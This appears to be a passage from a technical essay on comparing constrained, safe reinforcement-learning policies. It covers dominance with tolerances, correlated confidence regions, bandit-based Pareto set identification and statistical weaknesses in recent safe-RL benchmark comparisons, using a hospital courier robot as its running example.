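If π dominates π′ with tolerances, the improvement on one score adds more than 1 to S, and any loss on the other subtracts at most 1. So S(π) is higher than S(π′). In a series where each policy dominates the previous one, S rises at every step, so no policy can appear twice.

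Multiplying S by ε_r gives J_r − (ε_r/ε_c) J_c, which is a weighted sum with a penalty of λ = ε_r/ε_c per bump. Choosing the two tolerances therefore sets how many points of return a bump counts for, which exact dominance doesn't require. In the example, the penalty is 1 point per bump, and the weighted sum rises from 6 to 8.4. This limits how much return can be lost, since a series that saves four bumps must lose less than 4 points in total.

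But if the hospital values avoiding a bump at only 0.2 points instead of 1, the first policy is worth 9.2 and the last 8.4, and every step was a mistake. To avoid this, it should set ε_r to a fifth of ε_c, for example ε_r = 0.1 points and ε_c = 0.5 bumps. None of the four steps would then pass, because each gives up 0.4 points. If the hospital doesn't know what avoiding a bump is worth, it should keep ε_r as small as its measurements allow. It can also stop small losses from adding up by requiring every replacement to dominate the original policy as well as the current one.

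### Uncertainty in both scores at once

The claim that B is safer than A and loses no more than ε_r in return has two parts, and the hospital has to test both. If it tests each at the 5 percent level and requires both to pass, the chance of a false claim is still at most 5 percent, because a false claim has at least one false part, and that part would have to pass its test. If the hospital hasn't decided beforehand which score should improve, it has two opportunities to find an improvement by chance, so it needs a stricter level, such as 2.5 percent for each improvement.

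Alternatively, it can draw a joint confidence region, an area on the graph of return and cost that should contain the true pair of gaps. Let z_r and z_c be the distances of a possible pair from the measured gaps, each divided by its standard error, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. With plenty of data, the 95 percent region is the ellipse

(z_r² − 2ρ z_r z_c + z_c²) / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 5.99

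One policy dominates the other with 95 percent confidence if the whole ellipse lies where the definition of dominance holds. This test is stricter than the two-part test because the ellipse extends 2.45 standard errors in each direction along both axes, compared with about 1.64 for a one-sided test of a single score. Correlation doesn't change these distances, so it doesn't affect whether the ellipse stays within limits set separately on return and cost.

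Correlation does matter for a weighted sum. The standard error of a gap in J_r − λJ_c is

√(s_r² + λ² s_c² − 2λρ s_r s_c)

where s_r and s_c are now the standard errors of the gaps in return and cost. For PID and the fixed multiplier at a budget of 25, take λ = 0.1. The fixed multiplier leads by 0.92 points. If ρ is 0.8, because luckier runs on return also tend to cost more, the lead is about 3.1 standard errors. If ρ is −0.8, it is only about 1.4. Averages and standard deviations alone don't reveal which is right.

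Robots face a similar problem while learning, when they estimate the future return and safety of each action. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks to make these estimates and uses the spread between them to measure uncertainty. A common precaution is to use pessimistic values for both return and safety, as if both estimates were too optimistic at once. That is unlikely if the errors are negatively correlated. The chance that both true values are more than one standard deviation worse than estimated is about 1 in 40 when the errors are independent, but less than 1 in 1,000 when their correlation is −0.8. Assuming the worst on both can therefore make the robot give up return for no benefit.

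Li and colleagues use an ellipse of the same kind instead. They first choose a cautious value for safety based on its own uncertainty, then adjust the estimate of return for its correlation with safety. They note that the adjustment becomes unstable when the correlation is close to 1 or −1, because small errors in estimating the correlation then have large effects. A hospital with only ten runs would have the same trouble estimating ρ. *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (2024), which handles correlated scores, assumes the correlations are known and calls this assumption too restrictive for many applications.

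### Finding the Pareto-optimal policies by sampling

A hospital with many candidate policies can save test shifts by deciding after each shift which policy to test next. Researchers study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each option has unknown average scores and each trial gives one noisy measurement of them. According to *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (2025), a strategy needs rules for choosing the next option, deciding when to stop, and naming the Pareto-optimal options at the end.

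In *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) add limits that an acceptable option must meet, such as a maximum toxicity for a drug. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every comparison. In each round, it tests the option whose status is least certain and the option closest to dominating it. It stops when it can confidently class every option as Pareto-optimal, over a limit, or dominated by an acceptable one.

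An option that is both over a limit and dominated can be rejected for either reason, and the algorithm uses whichever is easier to prove. Checking the limits first can waste many trials. Suppose the courier's safety budget is 3, which is exactly C's safety cost. No number of shifts would settle whether C is within budget, but B beats C by 2 points and 2 bumps, so the hospital can soon reject C as dominated. Kone and colleagues found a similar case when they simulated a trial of an arthritis drug from published averages. The 75 mg dose was close to the required limits but worse than the 150 mg dose, and their algorithm needed fewer simulated patients than one that checked the limits first.

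The number of trials needed for each option grows in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the option's gap. For a dominated option, the gap is the smallest amount that would make it appear Pareto-optimal if added to all its scores, with costs written as negative rewards. For C, Δ is 2. For A, it is zero, because A already ties with B on return and the slightest improvement would make the two incomparable. The formula therefore gives an infinite number of trials for A. This is the same problem as with the two averages near 10, and no better choice of trials can avoid it.

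The usual remedy is to accept an approximate answer. *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification* (2023) describes a method whose number of trials grows with 1/Δ² only while Δ is above a tolerance ε, and with 1/ε² below it. The number of trials is then finite, but the answer may include options within ε of being Pareto-optimal. A qualifies at any ε, so the hospital's list may include it despite its four bumps.

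Dominance with tolerances works better here. With both tolerances at 0.5, the hospital has to show that B loses less than 0.5 points to A and saves more than 0.5 bumps. B's true loss is zero points and its true saving is 3 bumps. Neither value is at the 0.5 threshold, so a finite number of shifts can establish both claims.

The hospital may not need to know which policies are Pareto-optimal. *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies how to find only a few options that together serve all the objectives, without resolving distinctions that can't affect the choice. Similarly, a hospital that will install B either way has no reason to keep testing whether A's return is equal to B's or slightly higher.

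### How recent benchmarks choose a winner

Benchmarks often treat small measured differences as decisive. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe-learning algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs per setting. An algorithm counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and the safe algorithm with the highest reward wins. The scores come from 128 test episodes with the final policy according to the main text, but from training episodes according to an appendix.

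On the easiest version of a task where the robot drives to a series of goals, FOCOPS has a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian has a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS counts as unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian wins. A weighted sum would favor PPO-Lagrangian only if each unit of cost counted for more than 14 points of reward. With a tolerance of 1 on each score, the costs tie and FOCOPS dominates because its reward is higher.

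Repeating the experiment may change the verdict. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of each algorithm, they trained FOCOPS three times with its standard settings, but for 300 million steps instead of 500 million. FOCOPS then had a reward of 36.8 at a cost of 24.8, which would have counted as safe and beaten PPO-Lagrangian's 33.9 at 23.8.

Some wins also come from tiny differences in reward. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet down, P3O wins with a reward of 0.1, while four other safe algorithms get 0.0. PPO, which ignores cost, gets 15.6, so none of the safe algorithms has really learned to walk.

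Tomilin and colleagues measured how much their results vary by training every algorithm 20 times on the easiest level and calculating how far a 95 percent confidence interval extends on either side of the average. Over all tasks, this distance was about 90 percent of the average with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. With ten runs, it was around 5 percent on the goal task and 30 percent on the hardest tasks. If 5 percent applies to both algorithms' costs on the goal task, each interval extends about 1.25 units either way, roughly six times the 0.2 difference that decided the winner. The table with all their results still gives only averages.

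A narrow interval from a few runs can also mislead. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

More runs can't correct for poor settings, however. In a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one PPO-Lagrangian setting, the limit on how far each update can change the policy, raised its reward from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost stayed close to 25. FOCOPS had a reward of 50.3 in the same tests. With the original setting, FOCOPS dominates PPO-Lagrangian. With the new one, PPO-Lagrangian is far ahead on reward, but its cost is 0.7 units higher. A confidence interval around either average would not have shown that the comparison depends on this setting.

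*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes individual runs in more detail but includes fewer of them. Tetteh and Fleming used a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to spot danger in camera images from a simulated racing car before it hit a barrier, and raised the penalty accordingly. One version of their method also gives less weight to images that the model is unsure about.

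| Version, hardest track | Runs | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger signal only | 3 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 40.2 ± 12.6 |
| danger signal with the confidence adjustment | 5 | 31.8 ± 12.2 | 22.5 ± 5.9 |
| PID penalty, no camera signal | 5 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 22.8 ± 8.2 |

The confidence adjustment halved the return and brought the average cost below the budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming rightly say that this is not a Pareto improvement. The return fell by nearly 6 standard errors, but the cost fell by only about 2.3, which is too few to rule out chance when one side of the comparison has only three runs. An earlier set of three runs with the adjustment had an average cost of 30.5, which is over the budget, but the later set used a calibrated version of the adjustment, which may explain some of the difference.

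The adjusted version has a far higher return than the PID penalty at almost the same cost, so it dominates if the two costs are treated as tied. The gap in return is again nearly 6 standard errors. But with five runs of each, the adjusted version's cost could be up to about 8 units higher, so the claim of dominance holds only for someone who would tolerate an increase of a third of the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming also report a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two labelled groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

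Such comparisons would be much easier if papers reported the return and cost of every run as a pair. Readers could then calculate the correlation between the two scores and apply their own tolerances, instead of accepting a winner chosen by a cut-off of 25.
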